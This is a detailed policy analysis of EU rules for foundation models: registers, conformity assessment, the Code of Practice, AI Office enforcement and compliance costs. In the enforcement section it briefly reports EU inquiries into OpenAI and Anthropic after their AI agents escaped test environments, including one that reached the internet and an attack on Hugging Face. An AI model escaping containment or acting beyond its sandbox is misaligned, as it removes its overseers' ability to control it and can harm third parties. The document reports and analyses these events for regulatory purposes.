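The best argument for a register is traceability. Suppose researchers discover that Alder, the language model in the earlier examples, underrates applicants with career breaks, and that the database contains 300 hiring tools. If each entry named its model, an official could find the 40 tools built on Alder and warn their makers the same day. The adopted form does not require this, so the official would have to ask Alder's developer for a list of its customers or request the technical documentation of all 300 tools, and an applicants' association could not do either.

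The link would need regular updates, because a toolmaker that uses models through an API can switch to another in an afternoon, and some products send different requests to different models. An entry can therefore soon become wrong. Providers must keep their entries up to date, but the evidence from American agencies suggests that many would forget. Recording the date of each change would help someone rejected by a tool find out which model it used at the time.

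A register would also make missing information easier to notice. Developers can put their training-data summaries on their own websites, where a missing one is easy to overlook. In August, according to Mondaq, the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had not taken part in informal talks. In a common database, anyone could have spotted the empty fields. A mandatory form would also have kept companies disclosing information when they became less willing to volunteer it between 2024 and 2025.

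Trade secrets are a stronger objection to public registration than to confidential documentation, because a company cannot limit who reads a public entry. Section C contained no exception for them, although it required developers to disclose data sources and computing power, which they guard most closely. Lawmakers could have addressed this by requiring only categories of data and a range for computing power. A range such as 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would be enough for most research and would reveal little to competitors.

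Publishing remaining risks may also create new ones. If Alder's entry disclosed that its safeguards often fail against requests to attack a certain kind of hospital software, the disclosure would help attackers more than the public. An entry could instead list cyber offence as a remaining risk, with the details given only to the regulator. This would be less informative, but customers would still know to ask about that risk.

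The database would be useful even if few ordinary people ever consulted it, though their lack of interest is sometimes raised as an objection. Most people don't read company accounts either, but journalists, investors and competitors do, and they often notice when something is wrong. These users most need accurate entries that they can search and compare, and a shorter form would make those easier to get. The line naming the model inside each high-risk system would have taken a provider almost no work to fill in, and it revealed no secret about how the model was made. Some companies would still have disliked it, because customers might have discovered that an expensive hiring tool was mostly a set of instructions for another company's model.

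## Who checks compliance

Under the AI Act, companies do most pre-sale checks themselves. Outside assessors examine only some high-risk systems, and the Act requires no certificate for a general-purpose model. The AI Office has been the main outside check on model developers since August 2026. It can investigate them but does not approve models in advance.

### How a hiring tool gets its CE mark

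The twelve-person firm from the earlier examples needs a quality management system, a conformity assessment, an EU declaration of conformity and a CE mark before it can sell its CV-ranking tool.

Article 17 requires a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing, testing, changing and monitoring products. It covers data management, record-keeping, incident reports and the responsibilities of managers and staff. A company with excellent procedures can still build a biased tool, but it is more likely to notice the bias. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, small and medium-sized companies can meet some of these requirements in a simplified way if they have no partner or linked companies. Previously only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, could do so, and the hiring firm was too big to qualify.

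The firm assesses conformity through a procedure called internal control, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces. The firm verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the high-risk requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring match that documentation. If satisfied, it signs the EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the tool's compliance, and adds the CE mark.

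The European Commission's *Article 43* page prescribes internal control, in which the provider assesses its own system, for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including education, employment and law enforcement. The exception is biometrics, where a provider may do this only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a national authority. AI in regulated products follows the procedure for the product, which often involves a notified body too. When a notified body is involved, its identification number follows the CE mark, so buyers can tell from a missing number that the maker assessed its own product.

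The firm must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Replacing Alder with another company's model would probably count. If Alder's developer updates the model behind the API, the tool may also change substantially, and the firm may not find out until its rankings look odd.

Lawmakers did not intend self-assessment to be permanent. The European Parliament's 2023 text limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" and called for more capacity to carry it out. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools and other Annex III uses without a new law. It must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough staff and resources.

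### What Parliament borrowed for foundation models

Point (f) of Article 28b(2) would have required every foundation-model developer to set up a quality management system "to ensure and document compliance with this Article". The system would have covered the other six duties, from risk assessment to registration. Parliament added that developers could experiment with how they met this requirement. That was sensible in 2023, when nobody had much experience of managing quality in models whose abilities their developers had not predicted. But it would have made a breach hard to prove, because a developer with a poor system could have called it an experiment.

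Parliament did not require anyone to certify the quality management system or the model because, according to Recital 60h, there was too little expertise and auditing methods were immature. It asked the Commission and a new AI Office to review the rules for foundation models periodically. Another recital would have let suppliers of AI components apply voluntarily for outside assessment. A developer might have tried this, but would first have had to find an assessor able to do the work.

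| | Hiring tool under the adopted Act | Foundation model under Article 28b | Systemic-risk model under the adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | Required | Required, with room to experiment | Not required |
| Check before sale | Self-assessment by a set procedure | Developer ensures compliance, with no set procedure | Developer assesses systemic risks; signatories follow the Code's procedure |
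| Outside assessor | Not required | Suggested | Not required by the Act; required by the Code, with exceptions |
| Declaration and CE mark | Required | Not required | Not required |

The adopted Act dropped the quality management duty for models, but the Code of Practice includes part of it. Signatories must decide who in the company is responsible for managing systemic risks, who oversees that work and who checks it, and must give those people adequate resources. Routine internal checks of this kind might have caught the gap in Anthropic's filter for dangerous requests in less than eleven months.

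### The Code's legal effect

A developer can show that it meets its duties by following the Code or by another adequate means. The Commission and the European AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate in August 2025.

The Code has less legal force than the one planned in the compromise of November 2023, which would have given signatories a presumption of conformity. According to the recitals of the European Union's 2026 amendments, codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Only a harmonised standard would do that. The amendments also removed the Commission's power to give the Code general validity through an implementing act. The Commission must instead publish an assessment of whether the Code is adequate. A signatory can therefore rely on the Code as a method, but the AI Office may still find that the company has broken the Act.

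Signing the Code has practical advantages. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that under its guidelines the Commission places more trust in signatories, while other companies can expect more information requests and must give more detailed answers. The Commission must also consider commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as of July 2026. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta has not signed. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese developers.

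Meta still has the same legal duties as OpenAI. It can use its own methods, but it has to explain why they are adequate, and the AI Office has no agreed procedure to check them against. Supervising Meta may therefore take more of the Office's time than supervising several signatories.

### What the AI Office can do

The European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal talks with developers, called "technical compliance dialogues", as the AI Office's first choice. If these are not enough, the Office has three formal powers.

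**Requests for information.** Under Article 91, the Office can demand documents and explanations from any developer of a general-purpose model.

*Article 92* (European Commission) lets the AI Office test a model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult the AI Board. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

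Under Article 93, the Office can tell a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can instead offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk, and the Commission may make these commitments binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

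The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, refuses access or ignores a request. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, so the percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €5 million could in theory be fined €15 million, three times its turnover, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate. The 3% maximum also covers withholding information. Christoph gives 1% for this, but Mondaq explains that the 1% maximum is for misleading information about AI *systems*.

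A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, and the European Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Downstream providers can complain through a separate procedure. If Alder's developer refused to give the hiring firm the documentation it was due, the firm could complain to the Office, which could then demand the documents. A twelve-person company might still hesitate to report a supplier it depends on.

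Who supervises a finished product depends on who built it. A national authority supervises the hiring firm's tool, while the AI Office supervises Alder. If Alder's developer sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise both under the 2026 amendments. For such products, officials can also enter a company's premises, examine its records and question its staff. The Act's powers over models do not include inspecting premises, so the Office has weaker means of investigating how a company trained a model than how it built a chatbot on top of it.

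### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining these powers. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq's date of 29 August must therefore be too late.

Some requests went to developers of advanced models and concerned safety and security, including outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others concerned copyright and missing summaries of training data. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received questions about data and copyright, whereas Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives that figure as the total for both kinds of request.

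The Commission did not at first name the recipients of its information requests. In October it became public that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, as AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported. The Commission asked about their AI agents' escapes during testing. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company received two requests, with questions covering how the companies had changed their risk assessments since the escapes, and that the answers arrived on 24 November.

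On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month but might wait until January. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined any model developer under the Act by then.

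The companies can argue that the Act does not cover research and testing before release. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answers that the Office will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example. On this reading, a company might learn that the Act covered its test only after the test had gone wrong, which fits poorly with a duty to assess risks beforehand. A court may eventually have to decide whether the official is right.

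A quick fine would be unusual. Christoph compares the situation with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, whose main duties took effect for large platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that the proceedings still made companies take the rules more seriously.

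### Enough people?

Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The 2026 amendments require "adequate resources" for the Office, but leave the amount to the normal budget procedure.

METR's investigation of research acceleration at Anthropic took up to 44 researcher-weeks. If the AI Office spent that long on each of the Code's four main risks, for one model from each of ten developers, the 40 investigations would take 1,760 researcher-weeks. The 38 people in its safety team have 1,748 researcher-weeks a year, assuming each works 46 weeks. By this rough estimate, the investigations would take up the team's whole year, leaving no time for compliance dialogues, guidance or a second model from any developer.

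Most questions should take less time than that one, and the Office can hire outside experts, but it cannot examine every model closely. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, told Soares that the Office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. This is probably right for systemic risk, although it leaves fewer people to help a small firm whose supplier withholds documentation. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

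The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment. These would reduce its reliance on the companies' own results, but only if it can recruit people who know how to run the tests.

### Should outside assessment be compulsory?

Parliament's claim in Recital 60h that expertise was lacking is now largely out of date. In November 2023, Britain set up a government institute to test advanced AI. A year later, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. METR has found errors in Anthropic's risk reports that the company had missed. According to Christoph, the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea belong to an international network that is developing shared evaluation methods.

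There are still few independent evaluators of frontier models. Christoph considers the pool of qualified people even smaller than the AI Office's own small unit. A sudden legal duty to use them could leave developers queuing for the same few organisations, or encourage less competent ones to enter the market.

Parliament's point about auditing methods has held up better. An evaluator can report how often Alder breaks into simulated company networks. To certify the model, someone must also decide whether that rate is acceptable, but the Act sets no limit for systemic risk and there is no harmonised standard for models. At present, an assessor could certify only that a developer had applied its own criteria correctly. This would help to catch poor reasoning, but a developer with lenient criteria would pass more easily.

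The Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a systemic-risk model, in addition to testing it themselves. They may skip the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar one already assessed, or if they looked for suitable evaluators and could not find any. Parliament treated the shortage of evaluators as a reason to exempt everyone, whereas the Code makes each developer justify relying on it. The evaluators cannot block a release, however, and Meta has not committed to using them. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not require outsiders to do it.

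Developers could reasonably object to the delay. METR's 11-week investigation covered only one question about one company. A company that releases a new model every three months would spend most of the year waiting if each release were delayed that long. Assessors could instead examine the company's procedures once a year and test only major new models. Under the Act, a notified body assessing a biometric system already checks both procedures and documentation.

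Assessors can approve a company's procedures and miss a dangerous product. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that the French company Poly Implant Prothèse was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system. The EU's Court of Justice later held that the rules then in force gave such assessors no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine the implants themselves. Any scheme for models would need to include tests of the model as well as reviews of the paperwork.

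Outside testing can also be dangerous. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic's model reached the real internet during testing after a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside testing partner. Evaluators often need versions of a model with few safeguards, so a duty to use outside evaluators would have to include security requirements for them too.

The assessors' independence is also a problem. Under Article 43, the provider of a biometric system chooses its notified body, which gives that body a commercial reason to be lenient. The 2026 amendments contain a better arrangement for high-risk systems that fall under the AI Office and need outside assessment, such as certain biometric products that a developer builds on its own model. The Commission assigns the assessment to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays.

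Lawmakers could extend this arrangement to systemic-risk models. The Code's drafters estimate that this would affect only 5 to 15 companies, so compulsory outside testing is feasible now, provided that the results go to the AI Office and the evaluators don't have to issue a certificate. Certificates would have to wait until someone with public authority decides how much risk is acceptable.

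## Arguments for and against the approach

The argument for giving foundation-model developers duties like those for high-risk systems has four premises:

1. A flaw in a model passes to many of the systems that companies build on it.
2. Often only the model's developer can find or fix the flaw.
3. Contracts do not make developers do this, because they have more bargaining power than their customers.
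4. Duties modelled on the high-risk rules are a suitable remedy.

Someone could accept that developers should have duties but reject Parliament's list, because only the last premise supports that specific list. That premise is also the hardest to defend.

The European Parliament put much of this argument into its recitals. Recital 60e says companies can reuse each foundation model in "countless" other systems, and Recital 60g cites those companies' lack of control over how the model was made. Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models Considerations for Trilogue* called for due diligence along the whole value chain, "starting at the top", and objected that the Council's version let developers avoid their duties with a boilerplate disclaimer. Teichmann (2026) similarly argues from general principles that if duties follow control, foreseeability, benefit and capability, those who design and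 train a model should bear the upstream duties on transparency and safety.

European businesses were divided over requirements for foundation models. According to Stanford CRFM, the DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, wanted them, while the French developer Mistral complained about the burden. This split is not surprising, because such duties burden model developers and benefit the companies that buy their models.

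### Does the risk lie in the model or in its use?

*Give me compromise, or give me chaos*, by Marcus, reproduces several expert letters, one of which warns that a foundation model can be "a single point of failure for thousands of downstream applications". Suppose a qualified applicant applies to five employers, and each employer's hiring tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people. If the tools err independently, the chance that all five reject the applicant is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If all five run on Alder, the language model in the earlier examples, and make the same mistakes, the chance is 1 in 10. Each tool has the same error rate in both cases, so no toolmaker would see the difference in its own tests.

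The main objection came from Italy, France and Germany, which argued in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (November 2023) that "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology". Meta (2023) likewise told lawmakers that foundation models were "not inherently risky" and asked them to reject Article 28b. If Alder underrates job applicants with career breaks, nobody is harmed when a bakery uses it to write menus. If the law makes the developer remove that bias, the bakery helps pay to fix a problem that affects only employers and applicants.

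That is a good point about where the harm happens, but it doesn't determine who should prevent it. If correcting Alder costs €500,000 and each toolmaker can work around the bias for €50,000, correcting the model is cheaper once more than ten toolmakers need the workaround. Forty workarounds would cost €2 million. If the bias matters to only two customers, the three governments would be right, because two workarounds would cost only €100,000.

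The objection that the risk lies in the application is much weaker for dangerous capabilities. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a systemic-risk model to a powerful jet engine that could go into civilian or military aircraft, and gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example. Mythos is a general model whose skill with complex software also lets it find and exploit security flaws, so Anthropic restricted it to vetted partners. Even if the attacker's request counts as the application, a rule for downstream companies would not reach it when no such company is involved.

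The three governments partly conceded that models carry risks of their own, since they wanted developers to report bias studies and security red-teaming and to protect their models against abuse.

### What developers can foresee and fix

Microsoft argued that a developer cannot reasonably foresee many specific uses of its model, and that only the company deploying it can assess the risks of those uses. It proposed limiting the risk duty to "identified" risks. It also wanted to remove predictability and interpretability from the design duty, because application developers' decisions heavily influence both.

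This argument has some merit, since a toolmaker's badly written instructions can make a steady model behave erratically. But limiting the duty to identified risks would have rewarded developers for not looking for them, because a company that ran no tests would have had few identified risks to mitigate. Microsoft said that providers should make significant efforts to deal with known risks, but this has the same weakness.

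Parliament's phrase "reasonably foreseeable" does not require a developer to imagine every use. *A law for foundation models*, an essay on the OECD's AI website that broadly defends Article 28b, gives the example of GPT-4. OpenAI knew the training data contained language biases, since over 60% of websites are in English. A developer can foresee weaker results in Estonian without knowing whether its customers work in hiring or insurance.

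The claim that only the developer can fix a flaw is weaker, particularly for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Stability AI's *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models* points out that ordinary developers can reduce bias or toxicity in such models by fine-tuning them, without extensive research or computing. If Alder were open, the twelve-person hiring firm might be able to correct how the model treats career breaks, but it would first have to discover the problem without the developer's records of the training data.

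Users can fine-tune an open-weight model to correct its flaws, but also to remove its safeguards. Its developer therefore has less reason than other developers to correct every ordinary flaw itself, but more reason to deal with dangerous capabilities before release, because it cannot stop anyone from removing the safeguards afterwards.

### Would information be enough?

A small company usually has to accept a large supplier's contract as it stands. The European Parliament described such terms as "take-it-or-leave-it" in Recital 60a, and Stanford CRFM agreed that developers often have the power to shape contracts. The hiring firm cannot make Alder's developer run a bias test by threatening to leave, because losing its business would hardly affect the developer.

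The law could respond by requiring developers only to disclose information. A customer that knows a model's weaknesses can test for them, work around them or buy a different model, all without any bargaining power. Stanford CRFM proposed roughly this arrangement for most models in December 2023. Every commercial developer would disclose its data sources, computing, risks and evaluations, but only developers of high-impact models would have duties such as data governance, energy efficiency, red-teaming and outside audits. Disclosure costs little and gives the hiring firm much of what it needs, which is a good argument against imposing Parliament's full list of duties on every model.

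However, customers can switch only if a better model exists. Many models are trained on much of the same web data, so they may share a bias. Information also does little for people who are not customers. If someone uses Alder to attack a hospital, the hospital has no contract with the developer. Customers may have chosen Alder because it was good at finding software flaws, so telling them about that ability would not protect the hospital.

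Parliament's rule against unfair contract terms would have dealt with bargaining power more directly. It would have helped a small company in a dispute, but it would not have improved the model. The adopted Act relies mainly on information for ordinary models and adds risk duties for the most capable ones, which matches the argument fairly well. Its weakness is that nobody upstream has a duty to correct a widespread bias in an ordinary model.

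### Borrowing from product-safety law

The high-risk rules follow the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general scheme for product safety. The law sets broad requirements, standards bodies supply the technical detail, and the manufacturer shows compliance before sale. *A law for foundation models* says this has worked well for products such as toasters and toys, which are stable and have a narrow purpose, but calls a foundation model "mouldable digital plasticine". The essay still supports Article 28b because it adds separate duties that do not depend on a purpose. It also acknowledges that Article 28b came out of "a first brainstorming" late in Parliament's negotiations and would need standards, benchmarks and guidelines to make it clear.

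The three governments made a similar criticism when they opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models. A year earlier, BusinessEurope, a federation of European employers, had said the Council's plan defied the logic of the risk-based approach and asked for an impact assessment. The request was fair, because the Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models and its own assessment therefore could not show what such rules would cost.

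The objection that these duties are untested would block any first attempt to regulate a new technology, because every law is untested until it applies. Parliament's supporters could also answer that adapting existing duties should be safer than inventing new ones. But the high-risk rules were only a proposal in 2023, and they still have no operating record in December 2026 because the main duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. It is too early to know whether Article 9 will make hiring tools fairer or whether Article 17 will keep good products off the market.

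People disagree about what the delay to the high-risk rules means. The European Union's amending regulation attributes it to late standards and slow preparations by national authorities, which made the burden "heavier than expected". Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer cited in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most*, considered the original date practically impossible to meet. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the rules themselves demand too much and that the amendments mostly bought time. The delay alone cannot show which explanation is correct. If the standards were the problem, the rules may work once the standards are ready, but if Raposo is right, the same complaints will return in 2027.

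Parliament would have made most of Article 28b's duties apply before any standards existed to explain words such as "appropriate". Judging by the high-risk rules, developers would have waited years for those standards.

The amendments left the adopted duties for models on their original timetable, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes, and the Code of Practice gave developers detailed guidance in place of standards. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* reports that work on the code started in October 2024 and the final version was published in July 2025. This favours rules written specially for models over rules borrowed from product safety, but it shows only that such rules can start on time. Four months of enforcement is too short a period to tell whether they make models safer.

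### The three governments' alternative

Italy, France and Germany proposed "mandatory self-regulation". The mandatory part was a model card for every foundation model, a short document that would give users the information they need to understand how the model works and what it can and cannot do. The paper's examples include the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of bias studies and red-teaming for security.

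Developers would also follow codes of conduct, which could draw on principles from the G7's Hiroshima process. An AI governance body could help write guidelines and check the model cards. Companies could report a developer that broke its code, and the authority would publish suspected violations.

Developers would face no sanctions at first. If they repeatedly broke the transparency requirements without correcting the problem, lawmakers could introduce sanctions after an observation period and an impact assessment. The three governments also opposed a stricter tier, so the developer of the world's most capable model would have had the same duties as a small laboratory.

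In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, Bareis (2023) dismissed the proposal as a declaration of lofty principles with no outside check or sanctions. Bareis also argued that it would shift compliance and liability costs from the largest AI companies to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies. The criticism about costs is sound, since the hiring firm would have kept all its high-risk duties while its supplier had almost none. But Bareis was too harsh on enforcement, because the proposal allowed for an outside body and later sanctions.

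A more serious problem is that those sanctions would have applied only to breaches of transparency, so a developer that accurately described a dangerous model could have sold it indefinitely without risking a fine. Voluntary disclosure also declined after 2024, which gives little reason to think that publicity alone would have produced good model cards.

The proposal's one real advantage was that it could change quickly. A code of conduct can drop a useless test in months, whereas amending an article of an EU regulation may take years. The adopted Act kept this advantage by combining a flexible Code with legal duties and fines. It is therefore closer to the three-country paper than the paper's critics expected, except on sanctions and a stricter tier, the two points that matter most for safety.

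Many critics treated the paper as a product of lobbying. Bareis attributes it to pressure from Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes privileged access for large technology companies in the final negotiations. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that members of the European Parliament held 66% of their meetings on AI that year with corporate interests. Lobbying may explain why the governments took their position, but it does not show that the position was wrong, and the small businesses on the other side had commercial interests too.

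### All foundation models or only some?

Article 28b's worst fault was probably that it had no threshold. Stability AI complained that the text treated a fine-tuned version of an existing model the same as a powerful new one, and an independent researcher the same as a company with a compliance department. The open-source organisations Creative Commons, GitHub and Hugging Face asked for proportional requirements in a joint paper with EleutherAI. Microsoft wanted to exempt models that were not commercially deployed from the duties on design, energy, quality management, registration and ten-year record-keeping.

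*A law for foundation models* warned that imposing the same duties on all developers would harm competition by strengthening OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which could afford to comply quickly. It proposed that the Commission designate a few "systemic foundation models", much as EU law already singles out online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users. Other developers would only have to share information with their customers.

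If only some models need strict duties, lawmakers must choose a test to identify them. Google (2023) wanted any extra tier to depend on what a model can do in evaluations, and opposed thresholds based on computing power, number of users or training data. Stanford CRFM preferred a test based on a model's demonstrated impact on society. Stability AI would have applied Article 28b to open models only if they were used, or meant for use, in high-risk systems.

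| Test for strict duties | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (adopted Act) | The developer knows the figure before release | A small, efficient model may be just as dangerous |
| Evaluated capabilities (Google) | Closest to the danger itself | Someone must test the model to learn whether it needs strict testing |
| Impact on society (Stanford CRFM) | Finds models whose flaws affect many people | The impact appears only after release |
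| Use in high-risk systems (Stability AI) | Spares most researchers and hobbyists | Misses dangers such as cyberattacks |

Stability AI proposed that high-risk systems be allowed to use only models that complied with Article 28b. An open-source developer that wanted customers in hiring would have had to meet the duties, while one that only wanted to share its research would have had a much lighter set of principles to follow. This would have solved much of the hiring firm's problem, but it would have done nothing about a freely downloadable model that is very good at breaking into computer networks.

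The impact of open models is hard to measure because their developers don't know who uses them. Stanford CRFM compared this with scientific papers, whose authors cannot track their readers but can count citations. If every product had to name the models it uses, officials could similarly count the products that use each model.

The compute test is crude but easy to apply, and it has started to cover many more models. Bommasani and colleagues counted eight above 10^25 FLOP in August 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites an update from Epoch that put the number at 30 by early 2025, including six from the previous two months. The number of companies is much smaller, since one developer can release several such models. But if computing keeps getting cheaper and the threshold stays where it is, models far behind the frontier will cross it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study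 of British AI policy, describes compute as a promising basis for stricter requirements and suggests that regulators may later add factors such as training data, user numbers and dangerous capabilities. Such a combination seems better than any single test in the table.

### What compliance would cost

The only detailed estimate of the cost of complying with Article 28b comes from The Future Society, a non-profit that favours strict rules. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) puts the cost at 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment needed to build a large model.

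The researchers assumed that a company would hire five extra people for three months to evaluate a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. Three would be legal and operations staff on €200,000 a year, and two would be researchers on about €425,000, the highest salary the team found. They assumed the work would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. They estimated the cost of outside evaluation from expert interviews and costs in industries such as cars and medical devices. They took the cost of a quality management system, about €330,000, from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment for high-risk systems, and added €30,000 for documentation.

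| Training compute | Internal evaluation | Outside evaluation | Documents and quality management | Total | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Some of The Future Society's assumptions raise its estimate of compliance costs, such as San Francisco salaries and a second outside evaluation after a failed first one. Others make the burden look smaller than it is. The report measures compliance costs as a share of total investment, which includes buying all the chips, even though a company can reuse them for its next model. For GPT-4, The Future Society estimates this investment at €457 million, whereas *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025)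 cites an Epoch estimate of $41 million for the training run alone. Compliance costs of about €1 million are 0.2% of the larger figure but more than 2.5% of the smaller one.

The estimated cost of outside evaluation may also be too low. At the researchers' top salary, €410,000 pays for about 50 person-weeks of work, and METR's investigation of a single question at Anthropic took up to 44. If each of the Code's four main risks needed €410,000, the total for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would rise to about €2.6 million, still only 0.13% of the investment. The estimate also leaves out revenue lost while a company waits for results, which could easily exceed all the costs in the table.

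Even with these corrections, the largest developers could clearly afford Parliament's duties. The same may not be true of small developers, and The Future Society did not study models below 10^24 FLOP. The €360,000 cost of documentation and quality management is the same whatever the size of the model. Article 28b would have applied in full to a university group that spent €1 million on a small model, and the group would have had to spend another 36% before it evaluated anything.

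For the largest developers, the extra cost also depends on what they already do, because a measure that a company already carries out costs it little more than the paperwork. The Future Society counted only work that it thought companies were not doing anyway. An Oxford report, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compares the safety measures in the Code's third draft with the published commitments and practices of more than a dozen companies.

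Two other figures often appear in this debate, but both concern AI systems rather than foundation models. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate, made two years before Article 28b, that compliance with the Act could account for up to 17% of a system's total cost. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Germany's Federal Statistical Office put the compliance cost for one high-risk system at roughly $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year afterwards.

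The German figure suggests that the present rules may burden the twelve-person hiring firm far more than Alder's developer. It also gives a rough idea of what better help from the developer might be worth. If the developer's tests and documents saved each of 40 toolmakers a tenth of the initial cost, together they would save $2.4 million, more than the table's estimate for even the largest model. Nobody has measured whether the saving would be that large, but anyone arguing from the cost to small businesses has to count the customers as well as the developers.

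### Have EU rules kept models out?

*From Turing to Tomorrow* argues that most of the economic gains from AI will probably come from using it, with much of the value going to users instead of developers. On that view, a moderate burden on developers does little damage to growth unless they withhold their models from European users. BusinessEurope predicted in 2022 that Europe would be "cut off" from some systems. According to InsideHook's *Meta Pushes Back Against the EU's AI Code of Practice*, Joel Kaplan of Meta said in 2025 that the Code of Practice would "throttle" frontier AI in Europe.

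The best evidence comes from GovAI, a British research centre, which studied the releases of 375 large language models between June 2018 and May 2026. The Croatian news site tportal gives the main results in *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om?*. Companies delayed or withheld at least 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the United Kingdom, relative to the United States. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. Meta held back the most, delaying or withholding 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. Anthropic's web app for Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days late.

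These drawbacks are real, but the AI Act caused few if any of them. GovAI identified data protection law as the main regulatory obstacle, as the Euronews headline *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) also indicates. The Act's duties for models applied only during the last ten months of an eight-year period, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone. tportal notes that any effect of the Act will become visible only in the coming years.

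The UK comparison is more useful for judging how to write such rules. Britain kept data protection law much like the EU's but had fewer delays. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of how the law applies to language models. If that is right, companies hold back partly because they don't know what the rules require. Article 28b, which left the "appropriate levels" of six properties undefined, might have caused more delay than a stricter but clearer law.

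A count of releases also leaves out models that were never built, so a European start-up that gave up its plans because of expected compliance costs would not appear among the 375. The count does not show whether a delay did any good, for instance by giving a company time to fix a privacy problem.

### The case for stricter rules

Some critics think the borrowed duties are too weak. Bareis regards foundation models as high-risk in themselves and wants regulation before they "enter society". The Future Society recommended stricter binding requirements than negotiators were considering in December 2023. Its requirements would start at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the Act's eventual threshold. One letter in Marcus argues that a single unsafe model could endanger the public, so a voluntary agreement that most companies respect is not enough.

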